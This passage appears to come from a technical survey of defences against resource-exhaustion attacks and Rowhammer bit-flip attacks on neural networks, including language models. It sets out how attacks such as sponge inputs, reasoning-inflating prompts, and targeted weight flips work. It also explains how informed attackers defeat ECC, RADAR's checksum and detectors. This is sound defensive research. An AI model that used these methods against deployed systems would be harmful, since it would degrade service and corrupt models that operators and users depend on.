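A limit on computation works regardless of how the attacker causes the extra work. BitHydra's bit flips kept Llama-3 from ending its answers on its own, but the test's limit cut each answer off at 2,048 tokens. Operators can also limit the number of candidate boxes or tracks, running time, or spending. However, honest inputs sometimes need a lot of computation too, so a limit low enough to stop an attack may also deny service to legitimate users.

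### A limit on energy or time per input

"Sponge Examples: Energy-Latency Attacks on Neural Networks", the 2021 paper that introduced sponge examples, proposes limiting the energy or time a model can use on each input. Before deployment, the operator measures how much ordinary inputs use and sets a threshold above that. Any run that exceeds the threshold ends with an error message.

Sponge examples used 28 times the ordinary energy on the translation model, and a limit of three times the ordinary energy would reduce that multiple to 3. The same limit would have no effect on the grammar task, where sponge examples used only about twice the ordinary energy.

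The threshold is hard to choose. If 99% of legitimate inputs stay below it, a service with a million legitimate requests a day refuses 10,000 of them. If the operator raises the threshold to let these through, each attack can use more energy.

The researchers thought a cut-off would often be enough to protect a battery. But a self-driving car needs an answer in time, and stopping the computation doesn't provide one. For such systems, they recommended designing for the worst case and adding a fallback, such as slowing to a stop in the same lane. An attacker who can trigger the fallback, however, can stop the car. In their survey, Gu and colleagues warn of the same problem in systems that decline to answer when they can't verify a prediction.

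### Limits before and after an expensive stage

The survey distinguishes admission caps, which limit the work that enters a compute-intensive stage, from emission caps, which limit the results that leave it. Only an admission cap reliably protects the stage itself.

The maximum number of detections in the Ultralytics software, which the EVADE researchers lowered to 10, is an emission cap. It doesn't reduce the work of NMS, because Ultralytics runs NMS on the whole list of candidates before shortening the result. For 19,000 candidates that don't overlap, complete NMS makes about 180 million comparisons. If NMS stopped after keeping 300 boxes, it would make at most 300 × 19,000 = 5.7 million. An admission cap that let in only the 1,000 most confident candidates would limit NMS to about 500,000 comparisons.

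Either cap can discard detections of real objects in a crowded street. Phantom boxes may also displace real ones, because attacks raise the phantom boxes' confidence and the caps keep the most confident boxes. Gu and colleagues found no study that measured NMS time under attack with different admission caps, so this protection is plausible but untested.

In text generation, the two kinds of cap are the same, because each output token takes one step of computation. But a limit on output tokens doesn't limit prefill, so the operator needs a separate limit on prompt length.

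### Admission caps inside a tracker

The best evidence for admission caps comes from tests against SlowTrack, which fills a tracker's list with phantoms. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *TrackShield*, describe a defence inside the tracker that combines three measures:

1. Admission caps limit how many tracks and boxes the tracker compares at each of its three matching stages. They are always active.
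2. A monitor learns the normal number of tracks, new tracks and matches. When a frame looks abnormal, the defence limits how many new tracks can start.
3. If at least three of the last five frames look abnormal, the defence also deletes tracks that are very new, have few matches or have low confidence. A track must meet two of these conditions.

The researchers set the caps at about the 99th percentile of the numbers seen in normal frames. In the main test, the three stages could compare at most

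24 × 20 + 4 × 19 + 2 × 4 = 564 pairs

per frame. They tested the defence on a Jetson AGX Orin with ByteTrack.

| Situation | Average number of tracks | Tracking time (ms) | Frames that took over 50 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 20.5 | 3.27 | 0% |
| Attack, no defence | 1,677.7 | 139.90 | 100% |
| Attack, monitor's responses only | 365.0 | 44.18 | 100% |
| Attack, admission caps only | 489.7 | 12.62 | 79.6% |
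| Attack, full defence | 1.8 | 6.27 | 0.7% |

The caps account for most of the improvement in tracking time, but they limit only the comparisons. In this tracker, tracks that a cap excludes from matching can stay on the list indefinitely, and updating and sorting them still takes time. Deleting suspicious tracks solves this problem.

The full defence makes the tracker fast but nearly useless during an attack. It deletes tracks that are very new and have few matches, and every track starts that way, whether it represents a phantom or a pedestrian. As a result, fewer than two tracks remain, compared with about 20 normally. In one video, the attack barely worked, raising the average number of tracks from 41.5 to 50.2, but the defence cut it to 4. Gu and colleagues say they aimed to keep the tracker responsive, not to restore its accuracy.

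The defence's drawbacks are much smaller without an attack. Tracking takes about 1 millisecond longer per frame, and a standard accuracy score falls from 57.57 to 56.51. But the researchers set the caps using clean frames from the same video, which favours the defence. The tracker in a car that drives from an empty road into a busy junction might reach its caps without any attack. The search that produced the attacked videos also targeted the undefended tracker, so the results don't show how well the defence would resist an attack optimised against it.

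A cap also can't limit work done before it is applied. According to the survey, another tracker, which compares the appearance of detected objects, still took 10.94 seconds per frame. It spent 10.85 of those seconds analysing the appearance of boxes before the caps were applied.

A simpler defence limits the number of boxes that pass from the detector to the tracker, both in total and for each region of the image. According to the survey, it reduced the total time under TrackFlood's 8-step attack to between 1.01 and 1.03 times normal. With the RT-DETR detector, the setting that achieved 1.01 also discarded 58% of the detections in clean frames. The time saved is not worth the lost detections, because the 8-step attack had caused no missed deadlines.

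### Token and spending budgets

For language models, a hard limit on output or reasoning tokens works even if nobody recognises the attack. A request for brevity in the prompt can't enforce a limit, because the model may ignore it and a user may be able to remove it. Gu and colleagues report that one such instruction shortened answers by about 48%, and that CoT-Valve, which adjusts the model's weights, reduced the average reasoning on school mathematics problems from 741 to 225 tokens. Both methods save money on ordinary questions but don't guarantee a maximum length.

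Ordinary questions can need very long answers, so a hard limit on length often still lets an attacker cause considerable extra work. In the tests of Qwen3-Thinking with broken competition problems, a limit of 9,016 tokens would not have cut off any ordinary answers, but the attack could still have made the average answer about 2.5 times as long as usual, compared with 3.6 times without a limit. A limit of 4,000 tokens would have stopped most of the attack, but it would also have cut off some ordinary answers before they reached a result.

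PD3F, a defence from 2025, estimates how much computation each request will need, schedules requests accordingly and ends excessive answers early. According to the survey, it increased the number of requests a server could handle under attack by up to 500% on six models.

Many requests that each stay below the limit can still overload a service, and so can a single request to an agent. Suppose that each call to the model leads to three more, over four further levels. This makes

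1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 calls

With a limit of 4,000 tokens per call, the total for one request can still reach 484,000 tokens. The survey therefore recommends an additional budget for all the work that one request triggers, but it found no defence tested across a whole system of this kind.

The OWASP Foundation, which publishes lists of common software security risks, includes "Unbounded Consumption" in its 2025 top ten for applications based on language models. A spending limit caps the bill, but it can also let an attacker shut the application down by using up the budget. At the costs in the earlier OverThink example, a daily budget of $10 pays for about 13,300 normal questions but only 290 with decoys. Once the budget is spent, users get no answers until the next day.

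### From a slow stage to a missed deadline

Whether an operator needs such limits depends on how much a slow stage delays the whole system. If the stages run one after another and only one slows down, then

total slowdown = 1 + share × (stage slowdown − 1)

where "share" is the part of the normal running time that the stage takes. SlowTrack's slowdown factors of 453.8 for tracking and 28.4 for the whole pipeline fit together if tracking normally takes about 6% of the time:

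1 + 0.06 × (453.8 − 1) = 28.2

This is only an illustration. Both factors are averages over different detectors, trackers and graphics cards, and 6% is the share that makes them consistent, not a measured value.

Measurements from the TrackShield test can be used to check the formula on a single system. A normal frame took about 40 milliseconds, of which tracking took 3.27 milliseconds, or 8%. The attack made tracking 43 times slower, so the formula predicts a total slowdown of 4.4 times, close to the measured 4.5.

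The system misses its deadline if

stage slowdown > 1 + (deadline ÷ normal total time − 1) ÷ share

Tracking on this computer could become about 4 times slower before frames missed a 50-millisecond deadline, and about 20 times slower before they missed a 100-millisecond deadline. With admission caps alone, most frames still missed the 50-millisecond deadline because the average frame took about 52 milliseconds. The full defence reduced that average to about 46 milliseconds.

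An attacker may be able to choose which stages of a pipeline run. In *AESOP* (2026), Gu and colleagues describe an attack on pipelines of specialised models, in which one model's result determines which others run. They report that steering inputs onto the path requiring the most computation increased the number of operations 2,407-fold, compared with 117-fold when attacking the most vulnerable single model. When they tried limiting the buffers and grouping inputs into batches, the pipeline either slowed drastically or discarded 96.7% of its data.

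### Queues and fair shares

In a shared service, spare capacity determines how much an attack delays other people. For random arrivals at a single server, a standard formula gives the average wait as

utilisation ÷ (requests the server can process per second × (1 − utilisation))

The cloud server in the GateDrain study can process 36.5 requests per second. At 63% utilisation, the average wait is 47 milliseconds. An attack that raises utilisation to 93% increases the wait to 364 milliseconds. On a server twice as fast, the same attack would raise utilisation to only 47% and the average wait would be 12 milliseconds, but the operator would have to pay for hardware that is mostly idle when there is no attack.

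Another approach is to limit each user's request rate. In a token bucket, a user collects permits at a fixed rate and uses one for each request. In the GateDrain simulation, each account gets 0.69 permits per second and can save up to 5. If 25 attackers each send one request per second to the cloud, the limits let through about 17 of the 25 requests each second. But if the attackers spread the same requests over 250 accounts, each account sends only one every ten seconds and never reaches its limit.

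Gu and colleagues tested several defences against these 250 accounts. The table gives the delay that only the slowest 1% of requests exceed and the share of honest anonymous users' cloud requests that the system rejected.

| Defence | Delay for signed-in users (ms) | Delay for all honest users (ms) | Honest anonymous requests rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,738 | 1,738 | 0.8% |
| Budget per account | 1,730 | 1,729 | 1.8% |
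| Priority for signed-in users | 77 | 5,262 | 0.8% |
| Account budgets, reserved places and priority | 77 | 1,600 | 2.8% |
| The same, with a joint budget for all anonymous users | 72 | 85 | 52.1% |

Priority protects signed-in users but makes anonymous users wait much longer. The joint budget shortens the queue by allowing only about 15 requests per second, while attackers send 25 and honest anonymous users send 6. It doesn't distinguish between the two groups, so it rejects more than half of each group's requests.

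A rejected user still gets an answer from the small classifier on their own device, which limits the damage. Gu and colleagues estimate that overall accuracy for honest users falls from 89.7% to 85.5%. Without such a fallback, rejected users would get no answer.

The simulation also included attackers who knew the rules and used up to 2,500 accounts, sent requests in bursts or stayed just below the limits. The delay for signed-in users stayed under 90 milliseconds in all these tests, but attackers still accounted for up to 59% of the cloud's work. The simulation used measured processing times but no network delays, and it assumed that attackers couldn't get hold of signed-in accounts.

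For language models, Wang and colleagues mention VTC, a scheduler that uses fair queuing to divide resources equally between users. Equal shares stop one account from monopolising the server, but, as with per-account budgets, an attacker can get around them by opening more accounts. An attacker sharing the server with nine honest users gets 10% of it with one account and 91% with 90 accounts. An equal share of computing time also doesn't necessarily limit how much of the KV cache an account occupies, and a full cache causes the longest waits.

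### Detectors, cleaned inputs and training

A detector that recognised inputs that cause excessive computation would spare honest users these restrictions. Unlike a fixed limit, however, a detector makes errors that an attacker can search for and exploit. In 99.8% of cases, ReasoningBomb's prompts got past detectors that examined the input. Gu and colleagues report rates of 98.7% for detectors that examined the output and 98.4% for those that examined both.

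Cleaning the input has worked well against attackers who didn't expect it. In EVADE's tests, PDM-Pure, which removes adversarial patterns from images, brought the number of boxes after NMS back to 4 or 5 for all four attacks. EVADE counted only boxes, not time, and didn't test an attacker who took PDM-Pure into account. The cleaning methods in the GateDrain study failed against attackers who took them into account. On clean images, the strongest of these methods lowered the device's accuracy by up to 6.1 percentage points and raised the share of images sent to the cloud by up to 7.5 percentage points, so they added to the load even when there was no attack.

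Adversarial training makes a model harder to slow down. According to the survey, *Can't Slow me Down* used it to raise an object detector's speed under attack from 13 to 43 frames per second on a Jetson Orin NX. A 2024 study trained an early-exit version of BERT on texts with swapped words and synonyms. This reduced the average number of layers needed for attacked texts from 11.5 to between 6.1 and 6.4, no more than the original model needed for ordinary texts. But it also lowered accuracy by 8 to 18 percentage points, which many operators would consider worse than an occasional slow answer.

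## Defences that protect weights from bit flips

A limit on output length can stop a damaged language model from answering endlessly, but it can't repair the weights. Operators and hardware makers can also prevent bit flips, correct them, detect them, or limit their effect on the model. Error-correcting code (ECC) memory corrects flips in any data it stores, but attackers have defeated it. Some defences with lower overhead stop working well once the attacker learns their configuration.

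### Refreshing memory before it flips

More frequent refreshes prevent flips because they leave an attacker less time to hammer. GPUHammer managed about 16,000 activations per row in each refresh period, and a flip took at least 12,300. Halving the period would leave about 8,000, too few to cause a flip. But extra refreshes use energy, and they slow the memory because a bank can't serve requests while it refreshes a row.

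Target Row Refresh avoids most of this overhead by refreshing only the neighbours of rows that appear to be hammered, but attackers can learn when it checks for hammering. Blacksmith (2022), which activates different rows at different rates, flipped bits on all 40 DDR4 modules tested. Lin and colleagues bypassed the undocumented protection in GDDR6 by synchronising their hammering with the refresh commands.

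DDR5 refreshes rows more often, and early attacks on it mostly failed. In 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich and Google presented Phoenix, an attack that flipped bits on all 15 SK Hynix DDR5 modules they tested. They had found that the modules' protection does not monitor some refresh intervals. In one test, they gained full control of a computer in 109 seconds. Tripling the refresh rate stopped the attack but slowed a standard set of test programs by 8.4%.

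A newer design, per-row activation counting (PRAC), keeps a separate count for every row, so attackers can't use decoy rows to hide the rows being hammered. Lin and colleagues argue that graphics memory needs a redesign of this kind, which would not protect cards already in use.

*DNN-Defender* (2023) proposes swapping rows of weights with other rows in memory to disrupt attacks on chosen bits. According to its abstract, this makes targeted attacks no more damaging than random flips, without retraining, lost accuracy or additional hardware overhead. *DeepNcode* (2024), which describes a competing defence, disputes the claim about hardware and lists overhead in latency and chip area.

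### How error correction works and fails

ECC commonly stores 8 check bits with every 64 data bits, which takes 12.5% more memory. Seven of the check bits each record whether a particular set of positions contains an odd or even number of ones. The sets overlap so that the combination of failed checks identifies the position of a single flip. In the textbook version, the checks are numbered 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, and the numbers of the failed checks add up to the position of the flip. The eighth bit records whether the whole word has an odd or even number of ones.

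| Flipped positions | Checks that fail | Does the eighth check fail? | What the memory does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1, 4 | Yes | Flips position 5 back |
| 3 and 5 | 2, 4 | No | Reports an error it can't correct |
| 3, 5 and 9 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | Yes | Flips position 15 and reports a successful repair |

Three flips can make the same checks fail as a single flip somewhere else. The memory then flips that other bit to correct it, which adds a fourth error. Some combinations of four flips make no check fail.

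An attacker who can flip only two bits in a word can usually still stop the program, because the memory reports an error it can't correct. To corrupt data unnoticed, the attacker needs at least three flips in the same word. In 2019, researchers showed with the ECCploit attack how to find such flips by timing memory reads. Correcting a flip takes measurably longer than an ordinary read, so an attacker can locate weak cells one at a time without causing a crash, then hammer three in the same word together.

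Suitable words are rare. GPUThor found about 114,000 weak cells per gigabyte on the A6000, or one in 75,000 bits. If these cells were spread at random over 72-bit words, only about one word on the whole 48-gigabyte card would contain three. This is a rough estimate, because the A6000 uses fewer check bits than this scheme and real weak cells may cluster. ECC therefore makes a chosen flip far harder, even when it doesn't make one impossible.

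Lin and colleagues expect the error correction inside newer memory chips, such as those in the H100 and the RTX 5090, to hide single bit flips, but warn that attacks that flip several bits may get past it. DDR5 memory also has this kind of error correction, and the Phoenix attack succeeded despite it.

### RADAR: a checksum for the top bits

Error-correcting codes (ECC) protect every bit equally, but attacks on 8-bit networks mostly flip the most significant bit of a weight. In *RADAR*, Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021) ran 100 searches for ten flips each. All the bits selected on ResNet-20 were most significant bits, as were 91% of those selected on ResNet-18.

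RADAR divides the weights into groups, adds up the integers in each group, and keeps two bits derived from the sum:

floor(sum ÷ 128) mod 2, and floor(sum ÷ 256) mod 2

Here "floor" rounds down and "mod 2" gives the remainder after division by 2. These bits are stored on the processor chip, where Rowhammer can't reach them. Each time the processor loads weights from DRAM, it recalculates the bits and compares them with the stored ones.

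Suppose the weights in a group add up to 300, which gives the bits 0 and 1. If an attacker turns a weight of 5 into −123, the sum falls to 172 and the bits become 1 and 0. Two top-bit flips in the same direction change the sum by 256, which changes the second bit. Two flips in opposite directions leave the sum at 300, so the check misses them. RADAR makes such pairs hard to arrange by using a secret key to reverse the signs of some weights before adding them, and by building each group from weights that lie far apart.

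If the bits don't match, RADAR sets the whole group to zero. This does limited damage because most weights are small. Ten chosen flips reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet from 69.8% to 0.2%, and RADAR restored it to 66.3% with groups of 128 weights or 60.7% with groups of 512. (The detailed results don't support the abstract's claim of more than 69%.) With groups of 512, the stored bits took up 5.6 kilobytes and the check added 1.8% to the running time on a simulated processor. A standard general-purpose checksum needed 36.4 kilobytes and about five times as much extra time.

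Li and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the checksum but not the key or the grouping. Adding ten flips to cancel the first ten in the sums barely reduced detection. An attacker who avoided the top bits needed about 30 flips instead of 10 on ResNet-20. Storing a third bit per group catches those flips too.

RADAR's protection depends on keeping its key and grouping secret. *Rotated Robustness* retested it against an attacker who knows both, using three language models that each have a known bit whose flip alone ruins the model. A second flip in the same group kept the checksum unchanged, so two flips ruined each model undetected.

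### NeuroPots: decoys for the attacker

Guarding only the most dangerous bits saves effort but can leave a model vulnerable. Wang and colleagues tested an ideal version of this defence against their attack on language-model agents by blocking the 100 bits that the attack would otherwise have chosen. The attack still succeeded in 90.5–95.2% of cases because its search found other bits.

*NeuroPots* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2023) instead creates weak points to attract attacks. It chooses a few neurons at random, doubles their activations and halves the weights applied to those activations. An activation of 3 with a weight of 0.4 contributes 1.2 to the next layer, as does an activation of 6 with a weight of 0.2. But if a bit flip shifts the weight by 0.64, that contribution changes by 3.84 instead of 1.92. The weight's gradient also doubles, so a search that ranks bits by gradient tends to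 pick bits in these weights.

The defender then needs to check only the decoy weights, and keeps clean copies of them in protected memory. If a checksum doesn't match, the defender restores the weights from those copies. Across six networks for images and speech, this version lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points and increased running time by 1.1% to 9.7% and storage by 0.1% to 1.3%.

The defence detected all 50 simulated attacks on each network under DeepHammer's limit of one flip per memory page. It also repaired the damage in 78% to 92% of them, bringing accuracy back to within three percentage points of its original level. Liu and colleagues then tested four attackers who knew how the defence works but not which neurons were decoys. One, for example, avoided the weights with the largest gradients, and another ran the search many times and avoided the neurons it repeatedly targeted.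 The defence still detected every attack, but the average repair rate fell to between 75% and 82%.

An attacker who knows exactly which neurons are decoys can avoid them. To counter this, Liu and colleagues added more decoys and made some ordinary neurons less sensitive. This raised the number of flips needed on ResNet-20 from 14 to 243, but the attack still worked, and they didn't claim to repair the damage. *Crossfire* (2025), a defence for networks that process graphs, points out that NeuroPots doesn't detect changes outside its decoys, so it can't confirm that it has restored the whole model.

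### BitShield: checking the code as well

A checksum also depends on the code that performs the comparison. Some companies compile a network into a stand-alone program that contains both the network's instructions and any such check. *BITSHIELD* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) shows that flipping one bit in this program can make it skip the comparison. On average, 2.9% of the bits in the code could each reduce the network to random guessing when flipped alone. Storing weights as integers gave no notable protection.

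BitShield monitors the network's internal behaviour for anomalies and calculates a checksum of the code. It uses the checksum as a key to decode numbers the monitor needs, so altered code gives the wrong key and raises an alarm. Chen and colleagues report that it stopped 97.5% of attacks by adversaries with full knowledge of the system and added 2.5% to the running time.

### Making each flip matter less

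Binarised networks remove the top bit by storing each weight as a single bit that stands for +1 or −1, so a flip cannot make one weight larger than the others. In a sum of 500 inputs that are also +1 or −1, one flip changes the result by 2. *DeepNcode* cites a claim that one such network, RA-BNN, is more than 125 times as resistant to the Bit-Flip Attack. If 20 flips ruin the ordinary version, ruining RA-BNN would take about 2,500. The defence has no secret settings to protect, but the defender has to train the network in this form, and Chen and colleagues warn that retraining can change its behaviour. The defence also does not detect attacks.

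Weight reconstruction, which Li and colleagues published a year before RADAR, keeps ordinary integer weights but recalculates them during inference so that an error shrinks or spreads over neighbouring weights. After five rounds of the standard search, a protected network had 60% accuracy on ImageNet, while the unprotected one had less than 1%. *Rotated Robustness* lists weight reconstruction among defences that need retraining or fine-tuning, which takes a lot of computation for large language models.

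Training can also reduce the number of sensitive weights. *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (2025) combined such training with NeuroPots. With the same number of decoys, the attacker needed twice as many flips to lower accuracy by 10%.

### Rotated Robustness: spreading the outliers

*Rotated Robustness* (2026) protects language models without retraining. It spreads each outlier activation over many positions, so no single weight multiplies all of it.

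A layer multiplies a list of activations X by a matrix of weights W. The defence rotates both with a matrix Q whose transpose Qᵀ undoes the rotation:

X × W = (X × Q) × (Qᵀ × W)

The defender rotates the weights once in advance and converts them back to 8-bit integers, so the model only has to rotate the activations during inference. The result is the same as without rotation, apart from rounding.

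The rotation consists of many small steps, each of which mixes two activations a and b:

(a, b) becomes ((a + b) ÷ √2, (a − b) ÷ √2)

One round of mixing turns the pair (6, 0) into (4.24, 4.24). A second round spreads the value over four positions at 3 each, and d rounds spread it over 2^d positions at 6 ÷ 2^(d/2) each.

One layer of Llama-2-7B has 4,096 positions, and its largest activation is 9.44. After 12 rounds, this outlier contributes about 0.15 to each position. If a flip shifts a weight by 0.64, the error caused by the outlier falls from 6.0 to 0.09. Other activations also contribute to each position, and these contributions can add up, so not every activation is guaranteed to become smaller.

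Mixing everything fully would take more time, so the defence measures the largest activation at each position on 128 sample texts and mixes the positions with the largest activations most thoroughly. In Llama-2-7B, perplexity after 100 chosen flips was 5.3 when the defence chose positions this way and 181,000 when it applied the same amount of mixing to positions chosen at random.

The table compares the defence with three others under the same conditions. Forget-and-Rewire, or FaR (2024), redistributes the work of vulnerable connections. QuaRot is a rotation designed to make quantisation more accurate, not to stop attacks. The second column gives the number of chosen flips that pushed perplexity above 100 on eight models, in tests that stopped at 100 flips. The overheads are ranges over four models on an Nvidia H200.

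| Defence | Chosen flips needed | Extra storage | Extra time to read the prompt | Extra time per output token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2–18 | – | – | – |
| FaR | At most 46 | 1.4% | 149–759% | 51–221% |
| RADAR | At most 100 | 0.05% | 2–5% | −1% to 131% |
| QuaRot | 40, 43 and 80 on three models, over 100 on five | 0.02–0.10% | 14–68% | 4–15% |
| Rotated Robustness | 79 and 99 on two models, over 100 on six | 0.10–0.58% | 5–14% | 0.5–10% |

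RADAR and FaR may perform better than they appear to here. Their original tests used much smaller models and other hardware, and both may run faster with code written for this card.

The defence has little effect on accuracy. Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 5.18 when undamaged, and the protected version had 5.20 after 30 chosen flips. Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.5% on a subset of MMLU after 100 flips, close to its score before the attack.

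Most of the protection evidently comes from rotation in general, since QuaRot protects the five larger models equally well. The new method protects small models better than QuaRot does and causes less delay during prompt processing.

The researchers also considered an attacker who knows the rotation and wants to reproduce a known single-flip failure. Doing so took 1,906 flips on OPT-125M, 6,133 on Qwen2.5-7B and 12,197 on Llama-2-7B. The researchers acknowledge that a successful attack can take fewer flips. On OPT-125M, the ordinary search pushed perplexity above 100 with 79 flips, and an attacker who knows the rotation could use that search too. Nobody has reported a search designed to defeat the rotation.

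All of these tests allow flips only in the 8-bit weights of the main layers, and not in the scale factors, the normalisation layers, the embeddings or the defence's own data. The scale factors are an obvious target because in these models they are 32-bit floats. Flipping the top exponent bit of a scale factor of 0.005 turns it into about 1.7 × 10^36, and every weight that shares the factor grows with it. Quantisation removes the exponent from individual weights but leaves one in each scale factor, and rotation doesn't change that.

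### Faults that nobody intended

Chips also make errors without an attacker. When an error produces a wrong result without a warning, engineers call it silent data corruption. The fault is often in a processor's arithmetic, not in memory. In 2021, Meta's engineers described a processor that calculated the whole-number part of 1.1^53 as 0 instead of 156, which caused a program to lose files. That same year, Google's engineers reported in *Cores that don't count* that they found a few faulty processor cores per several thousand machines. In 2025, Meta reported a similar rate for modern AI accelerators, about one device in a thousand.

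*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 H100 cards. Meta attributed 72 of them to faults in the cards' main memory and 6, or one every nine days, to silent data corruption. In its first report on the Gemini models (2023), Google likewise expected silent data corruption to affect training every week or two. These figures include only errors that somebody noticed. During inference, a faulty chip may keep giving some users wrong answers until the operator finds and removes it.

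ECC corrects isolated flips in memory, whether or not an attacker caused them, but it can't detect when a processor multiplies two correct numbers wrongly. RADAR has the same limitation because it checks only stored weights. NeuroPots would also miss most random memory faults, since its decoys make up only about 0.5% of the weights in ResNet-34. To catch wrong arithmetic, operators can repeat calculations on other hardware or use mathematical checks such as V-ABFT. Caps on activations can limit the damage from extremely large errors in memory or arithmetic.

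A defence against a few chosen bit flips can worsen the damage from many random ones. *Rotated Robustness* tested language models with 3 in 10,000 bits flipped at random. At that rate, a RADAR group of 512 weights contains 1.2 flipped bits on average, and flips in the top bit alone hit about one group in seven. RADAR set so many groups to zero that all four models failed in each of their 1,000 trials, while the rotated models never failed. The test is far harsher than normal operation, where a few isolated flips would trigger few such repairs.

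Tests with random faults are a poor measure of what an attacker can do. In the same experiment, each trial flipped about 15.7 million bits of the unprotected Qwen2.5-7B, and the model failed in only 34 of 1,000 trials. Flipping one particular bit, however, raises its perplexity from 6 to 428,000. If a single bad flip caused each of the 34 failures, the model has roughly 115 such bits among 52 billion. At one random flip a day, hitting one of them would take more than a million years on average, but an attacker with the weights can calculate where they are.
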